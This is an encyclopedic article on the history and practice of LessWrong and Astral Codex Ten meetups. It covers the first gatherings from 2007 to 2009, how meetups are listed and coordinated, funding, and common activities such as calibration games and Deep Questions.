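# LessWrong meetups and the worldwide network of local rationalist groups

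## What the local groups are and where they came from

LessWrong is an internet forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, launched it in February 2009, and its readers have met in person ever since, in cafés, parks and private homes. Usually one volunteer picked a time and place and posted them online. Many of these gatherings happened only once, but others grew into groups that have lasted for years. Some attendees went on to work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. The gatherings are slightly older than the forum, which is one reason to begin with the blog that came before it.

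### Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and AI

In November 2006 a group of writers started Overcoming Bias, a blog about systematic errors in human thinking and how to counter them. Its main contributors were Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. A blogger who announced the launch that month in *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006) also named the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the founders and linked the blog to Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Transhumanists hope to use technology to exceed the ordinary limits of human bodies and minds, so this circle was used to thinking about very capable machines well before LessWrong existed.

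In February 2009 Yudkowsky took his own posts as the starting stock for LessWrong, a site on which readers could publish too, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. (The wiki of the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has early March instead. Little hangs on the difference.)

According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the site grew out of Yudkowsky's work on AI safety. Around 2001 he set up a mailing list, SL4, where he grew exasperated with people who could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift one's confidence in a claim. That failed, and he left to work on AI safety directly. When the work went more slowly than he wanted, he returned to teaching, this time to pass on the reasoning skills he thought AI safety research required. He hoped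 to create a self-sustaining culture so that he could return to research while still finding and training new researchers. On this account, recruitment was part of the purpose from the start. This is the site's own account, written years later, and it may make the motives look neater than they were.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped create to work on AI safety. Early posts use its former name, the Singularity Institute, or SIAI. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) split off from MIRI in 2012 and teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. It ran about 60 of them between 2012 and early 2020. In 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on people working to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

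Slate Star Codex (SSC) is the blog that Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular writers, started in 2013, around the time many core members stopped posting on the forum. He replaced it with Astral Codex Ten (ACX) in January 2021. Effective altruism (EA), named in 2011, is a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Its causes include global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Its overlap with LessWrong was once very large. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% of respondents had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2020 the figure had fallen to 8.2%.

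### The first gatherings, 2007 to 2009

Yudkowsky made the first call for a meetup in *Bay Area Bayesians Unite*, probably in late 2007. He complained that Hanson had fellow economists to talk to, while he lived in "the echoing emptiness of, er, Silicon Valley". Overcoming Bias had more than 2,000 visitors a day at the time, so some of them surely lived nearby. He put up polls and promised to look for a venue if at least 30 people answered. One commenter counted 52 responses before their own. Readers in Austin, Ohio, North Carolina and Boston asked for local meetups too, and Hanson wondered about holding one in Washington once he had seen how the Californian one went.

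*OB Meetup* (Yudkowsky, 2008), posted on 31 January 2008, set the date for Thursday 21 February, when Hanson would be in the area. The venue was a Chinese restaurant beside the train station in Millbrae, south of San Francisco. Before the event, *Classic Sichuan in Millbrae, Thu Feb 21, 7pm* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reported that 15 people had said they would "definitely" come and another 27 had said "maybe". Nobody posted a headcount afterwards, but the dinner clearly took place, because one of the last people to leave commented under Yudkowsky's scheduling post, wanting to return a forgotten umbrella.

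A month later, Yudkowsky had a free Monday evening in New York. In *New York OB Meetup (ad-hoc) on Monday, Mar 24, @6pm*, Yudkowsky (2008) announced that he and Carl Shulman, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, would be at a Starbucks on Astor Place. One person who came wrote afterwards that they had ordered the AI textbook Yudkowsky recommended and would try MIT's free undergraduate course, to get an idea of where they wanted to go with AI. This is a very early example of a meetup nudging someone towards the field, though what became of that person is unknown.

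The earliest meetups were single evenings that depended on where Yudkowsky or Hanson happened to be. In November 2008, a reader, Robin Gane-McCalla, set out to run regular ones in the Bay Area. The first was on 17 November at TechShop in Menlo Park, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Bay Area Meetup*, pointed out that a room with seats had an advantage over a restaurant because people might get to talk to each other. At the second, on 10 December, Gane-McCalla was to present his ideas on how to define intelligence. By then the organizers had a group on Meetup.com, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Bay Area Meetup Wed 12/10 @8pm*, urged readers to join it so that nobody would have to announce every gathering on the main blog.

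In November 2008, Bryan Caplan wrote on the economics site Econlib that his colleague Hanson was holding meetups "at cities around the world", though he was teasing Hanson and may not have meant it literally. Hanson had just written that the pleasure of sharing an unusual belief with friends is evil and poisons the mind, and Caplan asked whether he should therefore stop bringing together people who enjoy their shared quest to overcome bias. Caplan's own answer was that a group can also press its members to think better, for instance by expecting them to bet on a claim or drop it.

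Readers of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong met in the Bay Area on 29 March 2009, when LessWrong was less than two months old. Gane-McCalla led games meant to exercise reasoning. Anna Salamon, who later helped found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), had advertised them in *Bay area OB/LW meetup, today, Sunday, March 29, at 5pm* (2009). The meetup began at 5 p.m., and Yudkowsky reported getting home at 4:08 the next morning.

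London followed on 4 April. Six people met in a café above a bookshop, and Tomasz (2009) described the meeting in unusual detail in *The First London Rationalist Meetup*. They played a game in which they estimated how much maize Mexico grows while one player secretly tried to mislead the rest. They got 44.3 million tons a year when they reasoned from what Mexicans eat, and 2,600 million when they reasoned from land area. Tomasz was so sure the second figure was absurd that he bet against it at 10,000 to 1, staking a £100 donation to the Singularity Institute against one penny. He won, as the true figure, according to Wikipedia, was 22.5 million tons. The group then discussed option pricing, quantum computers and the prospects of artificial general intelligence. AI was one subject among many, though the charity Tomasz chose for his bet also worked on AI.

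In New York, Hanson organized an evening on 24 April 2009 while in town for a conference on prediction markets. About 15 people came over the evening, according to LessWrong Wiki's *NYC meetup group* (2018), and they enjoyed it so much that they agreed to do it again. One of them, Will Ryan, handed out business cards and created a mailing list. Another, Jasen Murray, became the organizer. Times and places were haphazard until August, when Murray committed to being at a fixed spot twice a month for at least two hours, even if nobody else came. Several people began coming every time, and the group later became the best-known example of a lasting local group.

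The Bay Area gatherings moved closer to the Singularity Institute. The guests at one in Santa Clara, announced in *Jul 12 Bay Area meetup*, included the institute's summer interns. Another, announced in *Bay Area LW Meetup*, took place in a house belonging to the institute. A commenter on that announcement had arrived thinking the chance of an AI disaster was close to 5%, talked to Salamon, and left thinking it was more like 60%. Both events apparently date from 2009. A Londoner could meet other readers without meeting anyone who worked on AI risk, which would have been difficult in Santa Clara.

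The LessWrong wiki page *Meetups & Local Communities (topic)* lists New York as the oldest group, in existence since 2009. As a claim about who met first, this is wrong. The dinner in Millbrae came fourteen months before Hanson's evening in New York, and by December 2008 the Bay Area had an organizer, a recurring event and a sign-up list. Even in New York, the Starbucks meeting came thirteen months before Hanson's evening.

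The gatherings began in the Bay Area, but New York is probably the oldest group with a continuous history. Its members trace that history back to April 2009, with a mailing list from the first night. The Bay Area's history is harder to trace. In *Towards a Bay Area Less Wrong Community*, Lucas Sloan recalled that around 2011 he had been organizing meetups in Berkeley for about eight months, and that 7 people came to the first and about 40 to a recent one. The enthusiasm of people who had visited the New York group had prompted him to think about how to improve. He seems to have been starting afresh. The older series across the bay, in Menlo Park and Santa Clara, may have lapsed by then, or it may just have been a long drive from Berkeley.

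### Meetup, local group, hub

These early cases show why it helps to distinguish a meetup from a local group. A meetup is one announced gathering, open to any reader, at a stated time and place. The evening at Starbucks and the maize game were both meetups. A local group is a set of people in one city who meet repeatedly and keep a mailing list, chat or calendar between meetings. In April 2009, London had held a meetup but did not yet have a group, only six people and a plan to meet again in about a month. By contrast, *Bengaluru LW/ACX Meetup Jan 2026* (2025) schedules a quarter of an hour at "the usual venue" for topic suggestions and follow-ups from the previous meetup, which only makes sense for a group.

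A hub is a place where community members and the organizations that employ them are concentrated, above all Berkeley. Unlike a city with one large group, Berkeley has many ways for newcomers to join, some of them hard to find. *Index of Rationalist Groups in the Bay July 2024* (2024) lists a taco night, Thursday dinners near the university and a reading group for Yudkowsky's essays at Lighthaven, the conference campus that LessWrong's parent organization runs. The index was compiled because many groups on older lists were inactive and conversation had moved into private chats.

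LessWrong meetups resemble several other kinds of event. An EA group may meet in the same sort of café, but its purpose is to do good effectively, while a LessWrong meetup can spend an afternoon on Mexican agriculture without anyone considering it off-topic. University AI safety groups have a fixed subject and draw mainly on the students of one campus. CFAR's workshops are courses that last several days, and participants apply, pay and learn from instructors. Conferences have tickets and a programme, and people travel to them. Meetups are often held alongside conferences, as when readers gathered in a New York hotel during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI.

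LessWrong's events page lists both regular meetups and other kinds of events, so a listing alone does not show which kind an event is. In September 2026 the page included monthly meetups in San Antonio and Sofia, a forecasting conference in Washington, an AI safety hackathon in Blackpool and a philosopher's talk at the University of Hong Kong.

The Riga group is harder to classify. Its LessWrong page, *Riga ACX*, has the format of a LessWrong group but is named after Alexander's blog, and most of its events are labeled "EA/ACX" or "ACX/EA", with no apparent reason for the order. The page lists ten events between May 2025 and February 2026. One was about alternative proteins, a standard EA topic. Another was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and a third was about an essay by Alexander.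 The meetup on 19 September 2025 was part of Meetups Everywhere, the twice-yearly round in which Alexander advertises meetups in many cities at once.

By the definitions above, this is one local group holding one series of meetups, but anyone who counted LessWrong, ACX and EA groups separately would count it three times. Lisbon also has a joint ACX/EA meetup, and in Hobart, Tasmania, the EA group grew out of an ACX meetup. The labels also affect survey evidence. If two people from Riga later took jobs in AI safety, one might credit "an EA group" and the other "an ACX meetup", even though they had attended the same meetup.

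### The network in 2026

For the spring 2026 round, Alexander announced meetups in over 180 cities, from Jos in Nigeria to Da Nang, Tartu and Hobart, in Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026). These were planned meetups, and the groups varied widely. Sydney's organizer reported a usual attendance of 10 to 30. The Singapore host was a standing group, the Singapore Rationality Salon, which meets twice a month and treats the round as one of its big events of the year, according to *ACX Everywhere Megameetup, Spring 2026* (2026). The Beijing organizer was new to the job and did not know whether the city had any other readers.

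Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Berkeley Meetup This Wednesday* that Berkeley's meetup is usually the biggest. He offered to answer questions at the June 2026 meetup if the sound system was good enough. In Baghdad, the organizer asked people to write to him before coming, because he had tried to host a meetup a few times and nobody had turned up.

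## How LessWrong lists meetups and supports organizers

The organizer in Baghdad had an extreme case of an ordinary difficulty. People who read the same website cannot see each other, so a reader who would gladly spend an evening arguing about it cannot tell whether the nearest other reader lives in the next street or the next country. Skyler (2026), in *Meetups Everywhere 2026*, imagines a city with a dozen readers, each of whom assumes there are no others. (Skyler Crossman, who usually goes by the first name alone, coordinates meetups for Alexander's readers.)

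A meetup listing is a public notice of a time and place, posted where LessWrong readers already look. One person commits to being in a café on a certain afternoon, and others can read the notice and come even if none of them know each other. LessWrong has rebuilt its listing several times since 2011. The network has also gained a coordinator, whose grant funding had run out by 2026.

### Four steps

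Salamon (2011), in *Starting a LW meet-up is easy*, reduced the organizer's job to four steps. The organizer picks a time, such as a weekend afternoon or an evening, and a place that is not too noisy, such as a coffee shop, a pizza place or a classroom. They announce both on LessWrong about a week ahead, then turn up with a sign that says "Less Wrong Meet-up". Salamon called everything else optional and offered to talk with anyone who felt unsure. The post dates from mid-February 2011 at the latest, because one commenter was planning a Seattle meetup for the weekend before Valentine's Day.

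Salamon argued that an organizer loses little if nobody comes, only a few hours spent reading a book in a restaurant. If people do come, she thought, they become better rationalists and the community gets stronger. It therefore makes sense to try even when the chance of success is fairly low. The argument was still in use fifteen years later, when Alexander, in his call for volunteers, *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026), told organizers in cities where turnout was doubtful to bring a friend or a book. The argument leaves out the small humiliation of sitting alone under a sign, and it is weaker for repeated attempts; the Baghdad organizer called his own efforts Sisyphean.

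One commenter could not see why regular readers needed instructions to arrange a meetup by posting a time and place on the site, but was sure the post would lead to more meetups and asked why. The best answer in the thread was that Salamon had also told people there was nothing else they needed to know. Would-be organizers worry about requirements they have never heard of, and they assume that somebody else is about to volunteer. Another reader said this reassurance was the main thing they had taken from the post.

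A better reason to hesitate was that a city might have very few readers. A user called Louie responded to that worry with visitor counts for the past year. The top four cities were London (56,788), New York (41,422), San Francisco (29,036) and Melbourne (24,199), and all of them already had meetups. Seattle, in fifth place with 19,475, had none, and there were also none in Sydney or Helsinki, which each had more than 16,000. Louie would have been confident starting a meetup anywhere with over 5,000 visitors.

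That was optimistic, since Melbourne's first two meetups had drawn 8 and 12 people and a recent one in London about 16, or one attendee for every 2,000 to 3,500 visitors. At that rate, a city at Louie's threshold could expect about two people, so the advice about the book was sound.

The larger cities on the list did better. By May 2011 Seattle had a meetup every other Sunday, and Toronto, which Louie had called the best place for Canada's first meetup, also had a regular one. A reader in Helsinki saw the ranking, asked in the comments who else was around, and soon had enough replies to settle on Saturday 5 March and suggest a café. Someone else thought that trying outside the US and UK was probably futile, and someone replied that it had not been futile in Tel Aviv, Jerusalem or Athens.

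Posting on LessWrong required karma, the points that users earn from each other's votes, and the lurkers whom Salamon had encouraged to organize meetups often had too little. Would-be organizers from Houston, Dallas and Dorset asked other commenters for upvotes so they could announce their meetups. Salamon's post now directs organizers to an "Add new meetup" link near their username, but that line may be a later edit, since early commenters were still asking where on the site to post announcements.

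### The weekly round-ups

By spring 2011, meetup announcements were cluttering LessWrong's front page. Starting in May, organizers posted them in the Discussion section instead, and every Friday a single promoted post linked to all the meetups in the next two weeks. One user regretted the change because announcements used to earn new organizers a good deal of karma, which had probably caused some meetups to happen.

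The round-ups linked to Salamon's post, and the post's links back to them form a long index of the series. The earliest round-up in that index, "Upcoming meet-ups" of 13 May 2011, named seven places in its title: Buenos Aires, Minneapolis, Ottawa, Edinburgh, Cambridge, London and Washington. By September the title had become "Weekly LW Meetups", and the series ran until at least 3 March 2017.

The titles give a rough picture of activity. The title for 22 February 2013 included 14 places, from Salt Lake City to Moscow, while some in 2012 included only two. The titles undercount meetings of the larger groups, which did not announce every meeting on the site. The New York group was very large and met often, but it appears in only a handful of titles.

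In May 2013 the naming changed again. Round-ups that included a newly listed meetup were now titled "New LW Meetup" with the name of the place, while the others kept the plain weekly title. There were at least 15 round-ups with the new title in the rest of 2013, 14 in 2014, 21 in 2015 and 9 in 2016. New listings therefore peaked in 2015, when LessWrong was already in decline. Mumbai was announced this way in November 2013, São Paulo in June 2015, Kyiv in July 2015 and Nairobi in April 2016. The last was Bogotá, in January 2017. Moscow was already in the weekly titles by May 2012, before the change.

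Counting these notices would not give a reliable number of groups, because some cities were announced as new more than once and others already had meetups. Kyiv was "new" in two consecutive weeks of July 2015 and again in December 2016. Amsterdam, Bangalore, Cologne, Dallas, Prague, Turku and Zurich were each new twice. São Paulo had appeared in the weekly titles in March 2012, more than three years before its notice, and Chicago, new in April 2015, already had a meetup when Louie compiled the visitor counts. Some of these were presumably fresh starts after an earlier group had lapsed, and others may have been a second event by the same organizer. The notices also went up before the meetups took place, so they don't show whether anyone came or whether a group survived.

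### From the wiki list to the map

LessWrong listed standing groups on a wiki page that people edited by hand. LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong meetups (deprecated)* preserves the old list "for historical curiosity", and it is much better evidence of which groups survived. It marks more than a dozen groups as inactive, on hiatus or dead, mostly in entries last updated in 2017. Buenos Aires had been inactive since 2014, Copenhagen and Salt Lake City since 2015, and Singapore since 2016. The page lists the Brussels group as dead. Brussels, Madison, Pittsburgh and Salt Lake City had all appeared often in the round-ups of 2012 and 2013, but none had an active group by 2017. Mumbai and Nairobi have no entry, which may mean that no group formed there or only that nobody there edited the wiki.

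The LessWrong wiki's list of groups goes out of date unless somebody corrects it. Atlanta's entry lists the group as inactive in July 2017 and active again, as SSC Atlanta, by September 2019. Copenhagen's still lists the group as inactive since 2015, although Søren Elverlin offered his roof terrace there to Alexander's readers in 2021. Singapore's has not changed since 2017, although the city now has the Singapore Rationality Salon. *Cultivating Gardens*, which includes a short history of the community, describes meetups starting in Berlin, Waterloo and many major cities during the Slate Star Codex years. Some of the groups that appear inactive on the wiki may have been replaced by groups named after Alexander's blog.

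The wiki now directs visitors to LessWrong's community page, which has a map of events. In 2011, a commenter on Salamon's post had asked for a world map, built from users' profiles, that would show how many readers lived in each square of 100 by 100 kilometers. LessWrong's eventual map of events is less ambitious but probably more useful to a newcomer, since each marker means that someone has promised to be there. In *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022), Alexander referred readers to the map for all of that year's meetups.

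Groups and events also have their own pages. LessWrong's *Boston Slate Star Codex / Astral Codex Ten* page links to the group's mailing list, Facebook group and Meetup.com page, and lists its events, including a board game test, a discussion of the local ballot and an AI safety salon. An event page has the address, a map code and a way to RSVP. For *San Francisco ACX Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026), the organizer needed RSVPs to send each guest a door code.

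Some organizers of meetups for Alexander's readers have no LessWrong account and do not want one. In 2021 LessWrong's staff therefore created an account and an event for every organizer in that year's round, as Alexander explained in *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021). Readers could reply on the site, and the organizer would receive an email. Organizers could take over their accounts by resetting the password with the email address they had given Alexander, or by writing to LessWrong's support chat.

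Meetups were now listed in two places, and the lists did not always match. *Feature proposal*, a LessWrong post from autumn 2023, reported that people were missing meetups because some were listed only on Alexander's blog and others only on LessWrong. Producing the two lists was already fairly automated. Skyler collected submissions in a spreadsheet and ran two short programs on it. One produced the text for the blog, and the other produced a data file that a LessWrong developer checked and loaded into the site, where each event was assigned to the account with the matching email address.

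After publication, latecomers wrote in to add their cities, and organizers changed the date or venue on their own event pages, usually without Skyler noticing. This left three versions, in the spreadsheet, on the blog and on LessWrong, with no automatic way to sync them.

San Francisco, for example, was missing from the spring 2026 list because nobody had filled in the form. Skyler had checked the Bay Area mailing list, found no recent San Francisco meetup there, and thought the monthly series had petered out. A regular replied indignantly that it had not missed a month in years. The organizers had moved their announcements from the mailing list to LessWrong. Skyler follows these groups more closely than anyone and still mistook a thriving one for a dead one, so an outsider who counts entries on a map is likely to make worse mistakes.

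The local mailing list often matters more than the map to people who already belong to a group. In *March Meetups*, Crossman (2026) put the Boston group's plans for the month into one email because there were so many. Crossman also warned that the board game nights held most Saturdays might move, and admitted getting a couple of February's dates wrong.

### The Meetups Czar

Early support for organizers was informal. Besides Salamon's offer to talk, organizers had a wiki page of tips, which pointed to longer guides. Later, they could share experiences on a mailing list and in a Facebook group. A user called Elo answered questions.

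By 2021, Mingyuan was coordinating meetups for Alexander's readers under the title ACX Meetup Czar. Skyler, from the Boston group, took over in January 2023, according to the *Skyler* entry in an online index to Alexander's blog. Skyler writes on LessWrong as Screwtape, so the site credits the autumn list, *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025), to Screwtape and Scott Alexander.

Skyler's job includes a good deal of clerical work, such as keeping the spreadsheet, formatting the lists, sending reminders and follow-up surveys, and reimbursing organizers. Skyler also advises beginners and handles complaints that have to go beyond the local organizers.

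The coordinator also has some say over which meetups get advertised. Alexander's blog promotes one per city in each round, and Skyler often leaves out meetups within 30 to 60 minutes of each other to get one big gathering instead of several small ones. Locals can argue for an exception. When a Londoner proposed a smaller meetup for the city's southern edge in 2026, Skyler first thought it too close to the main one, then offered to add it if locals thought people there would not make the trip.

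If several people volunteer for the same city, Skyler puts them in touch, shows them each other's plans, makes a light recommendation and lets them decide (Skyler, 2026, *Fall Meetups 2026*). In spring 2026, Alexander warned LessWrong and EA groups that he might prefer a meetup specifically for his own readers over theirs, especially if their group existed for activism rather than mainly for socializing.

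Having too few volunteers is the more awkward problem. In most rounds, at least one active group is left off the list because everyone in it expected somebody else to fill in the form. Seattle routinely has three to five volunteers, but Berkeley went three years without one from anywhere in California, and someone from Boston had to run its meetup. Berkeley readers apparently held back because they knew there were others nearby, whereas readers in small cities do so because they think they are alone.

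Much like Salamon, Skyler advises beginners to choose a time and a café or park, write "ACX" on a piece of paper and show up. Skyler is 99% confident that a stranger who does this will do at least okay.

Soon after taking the job, Skyler also scheduled an online organizers' conference for 1 April 2023. Alexander announced it in *Open Thread 267*, specifically mentioning people planning their first meetup. That autumn, attendees around the US recorded conversations for a podcast, ACX Everywhere 2023 (2023), and in one episode Skyler discussed running meetups.

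*Irresponsible and Unreasonable Takes on Meetups Organizing* is blunter. Skyler wrote it at one in the morning, just after running a large gathering for rationalists from the US East Coast, on about twelve hours' sleep in three days. Its first advice is to hold meetups when and where it suits the organizer. A volunteer who dreads the trip is unlikely to keep making it for years, so the advice makes sense even though it sounds selfish.

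### Who pays

Most meetups cost very little because organizers volunteer their time and use parks, cafés and their own homes. The central expenses are the coordinator's work and small reimbursements for things like name tags, food and drinks.

Grants have covered at least some of this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $140,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for general support of a project called Rationality Meetups, with CFAR as the receiving charity. Skyler's work email address uses the same name, so the money very probably paid for the coordinator's post and its budget.

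Tallinn is also a major funder of AI safety, and the same list includes $214,000 from him for an organization called SaferAI. This is weak evidence that he funded meetups to recruit people into AI safety. He also gave to causes outside AI, including $482,000 to Pronatalist.org, and the meetups grant had no stated purpose beyond general support.

By 2026 money was short. In March Alexander warned organizers that reimbursements would probably be slower than the year before, and Skyler confirmed the delay in the comments. In the autumn call for organizers, Skyler wrote that "nobody's given me any grants this year" but still offered to pay, very slowly, for name tags, snacks and bottled water.

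Earlier funding had required Skyler not to endorse political candidates while doing meetup work, and Skyler had mostly stayed away from the voter guides that Alexander's readers write at meetups before American elections. Without a grant, that restriction no longer applied. Skyler, who says politics is loathsome, agreed to coordinate the guides for autumn 2026, though organizers of those meetups had to buy their own snacks.

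The listing continued, and in October 2026 Skyler created LessWrong events for organizers who had not made their own and added anyone who asked as a co-organizer. People moving to a new city still write to ask whether it has a group, and Skyler recommends the twice-yearly lists as a chance to check for "signs of life". The listing depends heavily on Skyler, who works from a spreadsheet, and on the goodwill of LessWrong's developers. It is cheap enough to have survived a year without grants, but it might not survive Skyler's departure if the next coordinator needed a salary.

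## What people do at meetups and what meetups are for

A meetup may be a discussion of decision theory or a sing-along. Organizers have copied activities from each other for years, and LessWrong now has a category for ready-made ones, *Meetups (specific examples)*. Organizers differ on what the activities are for. Some want company, some want practice in reasoning, and some hope that projects and careers will come out of them. A meetup can serve one of these purposes without serving the others.

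### From open conversation to calibration games

The most common activity at meetups is talking. *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* (Mingyuan, 2017) collects reports on 43 of the meetups that Alexander had advertised that spring. At most of them, people talked informally in groups of about seven, on subjects such as the blog, AI, politics and programming. A few organizers brought things to do, including origami and diffraction glasses, but people mostly just wanted to talk.

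Regular groups tend to plan more. *Meetup Cookbook* (Maia, 2018) describes the routines that she and her spouse used for six years of LessWrong meetups, first in Washington and then in San Francisco. For a reading discussion, the organizer picks two short articles, brings printed copies for anyone who hasn't read them, and splits attendees into two groups. The San Francisco group rarely held these discussions because they took preparation, until someone suggested choosing the articles on the spot. People now paste links into a shared document, vote, read the winner in silence and talk about it for an hour. If several people want to speak at once, they hold up fingers to show their place in the queue. Some organizers elsewhere expect everyone to have done the reading beforehand, because slowing down for those who haven't punishes the people who prepared.

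Short talks last seven minutes, with three more for questions, and need no rehearsal. One of Maia's guests explained how airlines organize fresh food for their flights. At most half the talks may be about programming, which suggests that many attendees are programmers. On other evenings people work side by side on their own projects in 25-minute stretches, or describe a problem in their lives and let others try to help. People also play board games on many evenings. Maia pairs the games with group singing because a straw poll showed that most people who disliked board games liked to sing.

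Some activities are meant to train reasoning. In a calibration exercise, people assign probabilities to factual statements, such as that Japan has more than 100 million inhabitants, and then check the answers. A well-calibrated person is right about 80% of the time when 80% confident. In an estimation exercise, people work out a rough figure from other rough figures, as they did for the Mexican maize harvest at the first London meetup. Players often score these estimates by order of magnitude, but it is easy to round them incorrectly. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 1,000 and 10,000 is 1,000 × √10, or about 3,160, so an estimate of 3,680 rounds up to 10,000.

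The London game, in which one player secretly misleads the others, is called Paranoid Debating. LessWrong's wiki recommended it to organizers along with poker and Biased Pandemic, an adaptation of the board game Pandemic. Other groups hold sessions of reasoning exercises called "dojos", after martial arts training halls. About once a year, Maia's group also spent an evening planning, and each person in turn said what they were getting out of the meetup and what they would change.

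### An evening of Deep Questions

Deep Questions, one of Maia's recipes, takes little preparation. For a San Francisco meetup of ten people, for example, the organizer would announce it about a week ahead and write a list of open-ended questions. People would start arriving at 6:15, chat, and perhaps order food together. The activity would begin between 6:45 and 7:00 so that latecomers don't miss it.

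The organizer counts around the room from one to five, twice, and people with the same number form a pair. The organizer then reads out a question. One partner answers for six minutes while the other listens, and then they switch. Afterwards everyone holds up a hand to rate the question, high if they liked it and low if they hated it. One person from each pair moves clockwise to a new partner, and the same people move each time.

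Each question takes twelve minutes, so five take an hour. By then everyone has talked at length with five of the other nine people, which seldom happens when ten people sit around one table. Nobody has to share more than they want to. The formal part ends around eight, and conversation goes on until about nine.

The group adopted the Deep Questions format after its first planning evening, where people discussed whether the meetup was helping them form connections. The format is therefore a way to make friends, though it looks like a philosophy exercise. In the announcements, Maia also encourages people to drop the planned topic if they would have more fun talking about something else.

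### What the guides recommend

LessWrong's page *Meetups & Local Communities (topic)* lists dozens of guides and essays, including a 2012 guide by Kaj Sotala, a 2018 guide by Maia, and Skyler's 2022 guide, *Running a Basic Meetup*.

The most ambitious meetup guide is *How to Run a Successful Less Wrong Meetup* (Sotala, 2012), a 33-page booklet that draws on consultations with more than a dozen organizers. It covers choosing a venue, attracting members, handling conflicts and running long-term projects, and it describes nearly 20 games and exercises. A section on building a "team of heroes" divides a group's work into roles, from visionaries to organizers. Sotala wrote for people who come to have fun as well as for those who want to improve themselves and the world.

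Maia's cookbook has a narrower aim. It is for social meetups in places that have no community yet, and Maia explicitly leaves out dojos and large projects. Maia assumes that guests are somewhat socially awkward, know the website, and are often new to meeting its readers in person. Two people who can stand in for each other are enough to run everything. Maia also advises against bothering with RSVPs, which are a poor guide to who turns up.

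Skyler's guide is even shorter. It covers only the basics of getting people together and deliberately leaves open what they will do. Skyler reasons that many people enjoy a chance to socialize and will be glad someone arranged it. For anyone who wants to sustain a community, Skyler recommends more detailed guides, particularly Sotala's.

The three guides differ mostly because they are written for organizers at different stages. A new organizer doesn't need to find a visionary, while a group of forty probably needs more than a sign and a table. But Sotala and Maia do disagree about whether self-improvement and projects should be standard meetup activities. None of the guides is based on comparing groups that followed its advice with groups that did not. Maia drew on experience in two cities, and Skyler cited anecdotal experience and asked readers for data.

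### Company, practice and projects

*Building a Community Institution In Five Hours A Week* (2017), apparently by the same couple as the cookbook, opens by advising organizers to have a purpose, because "have a meetup" is not one. An organizer who wants to welcome newcomers will get people talking, while one who wants to train reasoning will keep the discussion on track. Alexander drew a similar lesson from a hypothetical atheist club whose members feel they ought to plan films and speakers. In a passage quoted in *Reasons for EA Meetups to Exist*, he wrote that if they only wanted to meet other atheists, they should just hang out.

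If the purpose is company, a meetup succeeds when people come back, make friends and see each other elsewhere. Maia has some evidence of this from the Washington meetup, which drew between zero and three people when the couple took over and seven to ten a week when they left. Another 20 to 30 came now and then, and some attendees had become friends outside the meetup. Attendance is an imperfect measure, though, because people who have made enough friends may stop needing the meetup. Maia calls this "graduating" and has no solution to it.

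It is harder to judge whether meetups improve reasoning. Evidence that they do would be attendees reasoning better on problems they had not rehearsed, and improving more than similar readers who stayed at home. Enjoying a calibration game is not evidence of improvement. *Irresponsible and Unreasonable Takes on Meetups Organizing* describes how Skyler, who wants people both to make friends and to learn rationality, tried to combine the two in an opening speech at the 2025 East Coast gathering. Everyone had to introduce themselves to a stranger three times, and the third time they also had to ask for the formula of Bayes' theorem. The exercise clearly produced introductions, but it is unclear whether anyone used the theorem the following week.

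Meetups succeed in helping projects and careers when they lead to an organization, a piece of research or a job that would not otherwise have come about. Some people have attended with this in mind. In *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective*, Alexander (2019) recalled that several effective altruists came to meetups on his 2019 American tour to talk to people about their movement. A change of attitude may come first. Commenting on Commander Zander's *Notes on Meetup Ideas* (2025), Raemon, a LessWrong developer, credited "research meetups" with helping to create a sense that "we can actually figure things out". This is encouraging, but it is one person's recollection of an attitude rather than an example of finished research.

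Mingyuan started a group in Chicago, then realized she had no goal beyond starting it. To find out what purposes meetups served, she interviewed members and organizers of eight groups around the world and collected anecdotes from dozens more for *What Are Meetups Actually Trying to Accomplish?* (2018). People told her that meetups had drawn them into the community, kept them motivated, and led them to CFAR workshops or to cities where they could work on reducing the risk of human extinction. Some groups also studied AI safety, but Mingyuan did not know enough about them to guess at their impact.

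She thought it fine for groups to want different things, but she worked on meetups because they seemed to have produced people and work that had "maybe marginally" made extinction less likely. She said she did not know how common such cases were. Her method could not have shown this, since people involved in a group are more likely to have benefited from it than those who came once and left, and those involved had to guess what they would have done otherwise.

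The interviews are better evidence about how groups work. Successful groups usually had at least two people in organizing roles, and their members spent time together outside scheduled events. Mingyuan recommended mixing structured and unstructured events, because people in purely formal groups make fewer friends and purely informal groups get little done. Seattle's reading group always went to dinner after its discussions. Berlin had separate dojos, social meetups and a group for reading Yudkowsky's essays, and different people ran them. A city with enough volunteers can hold different events for different purposes and let members choose which to attend.

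One commenter wanted organizers to be much more forceful. This person had benefited most from a fraternity's hazing, week-long meditation retreats and CFAR, in that order. The hazing and the retreats had worked mostly by creating situations where the right behavior came naturally. The commenter argued that if social pressure can get people to meditate in pain for six hours a day, it can get them to examine their deepest beliefs for two. This may well be true, but strangers would no longer find it easy to drop in on a group that tried it.

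### The craft and the community

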